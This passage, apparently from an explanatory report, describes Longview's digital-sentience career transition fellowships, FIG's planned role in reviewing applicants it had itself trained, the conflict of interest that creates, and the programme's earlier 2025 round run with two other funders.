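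Longview seems to have had FIG's fellows in mind as future applicants. One of its examples of a good candidate is a participant in a programme "such as MATS or FIG" who wants to continue with the same mentor (MATS trains AI safety researchers). Someone on Sebo's team would have been a strong applicant. Longview was less interested in purely theoretical philosophy of mind, but it wanted work on how society should respond to digital minds. Its list of open questions included whether an AI's identity lies in its character, its weights or its hardware.

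The arrangement also creates a possible conflict of interest, because FIG would help review applications from people it had selected and supported. Its staff would know more about these applicants than a CV could show, but they would also have a reason to want them to succeed, since a funded career in the field would reflect well on the fellowship. Longview's call has no rule for such cases.

Longview had run a similar programme the year before without any known involvement from FIG. *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities* advertised Career Transition Fellowships with a deadline of 9 July 2025. According to *Digital Minds in 2025*, they were part of the Digital Sentience Consortium, which Longview ran with two other funders, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund. FIG was therefore joining an established programme. It was still very small around the time of that first round, with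 only Mehta and Dawes on its team page in July 2025.
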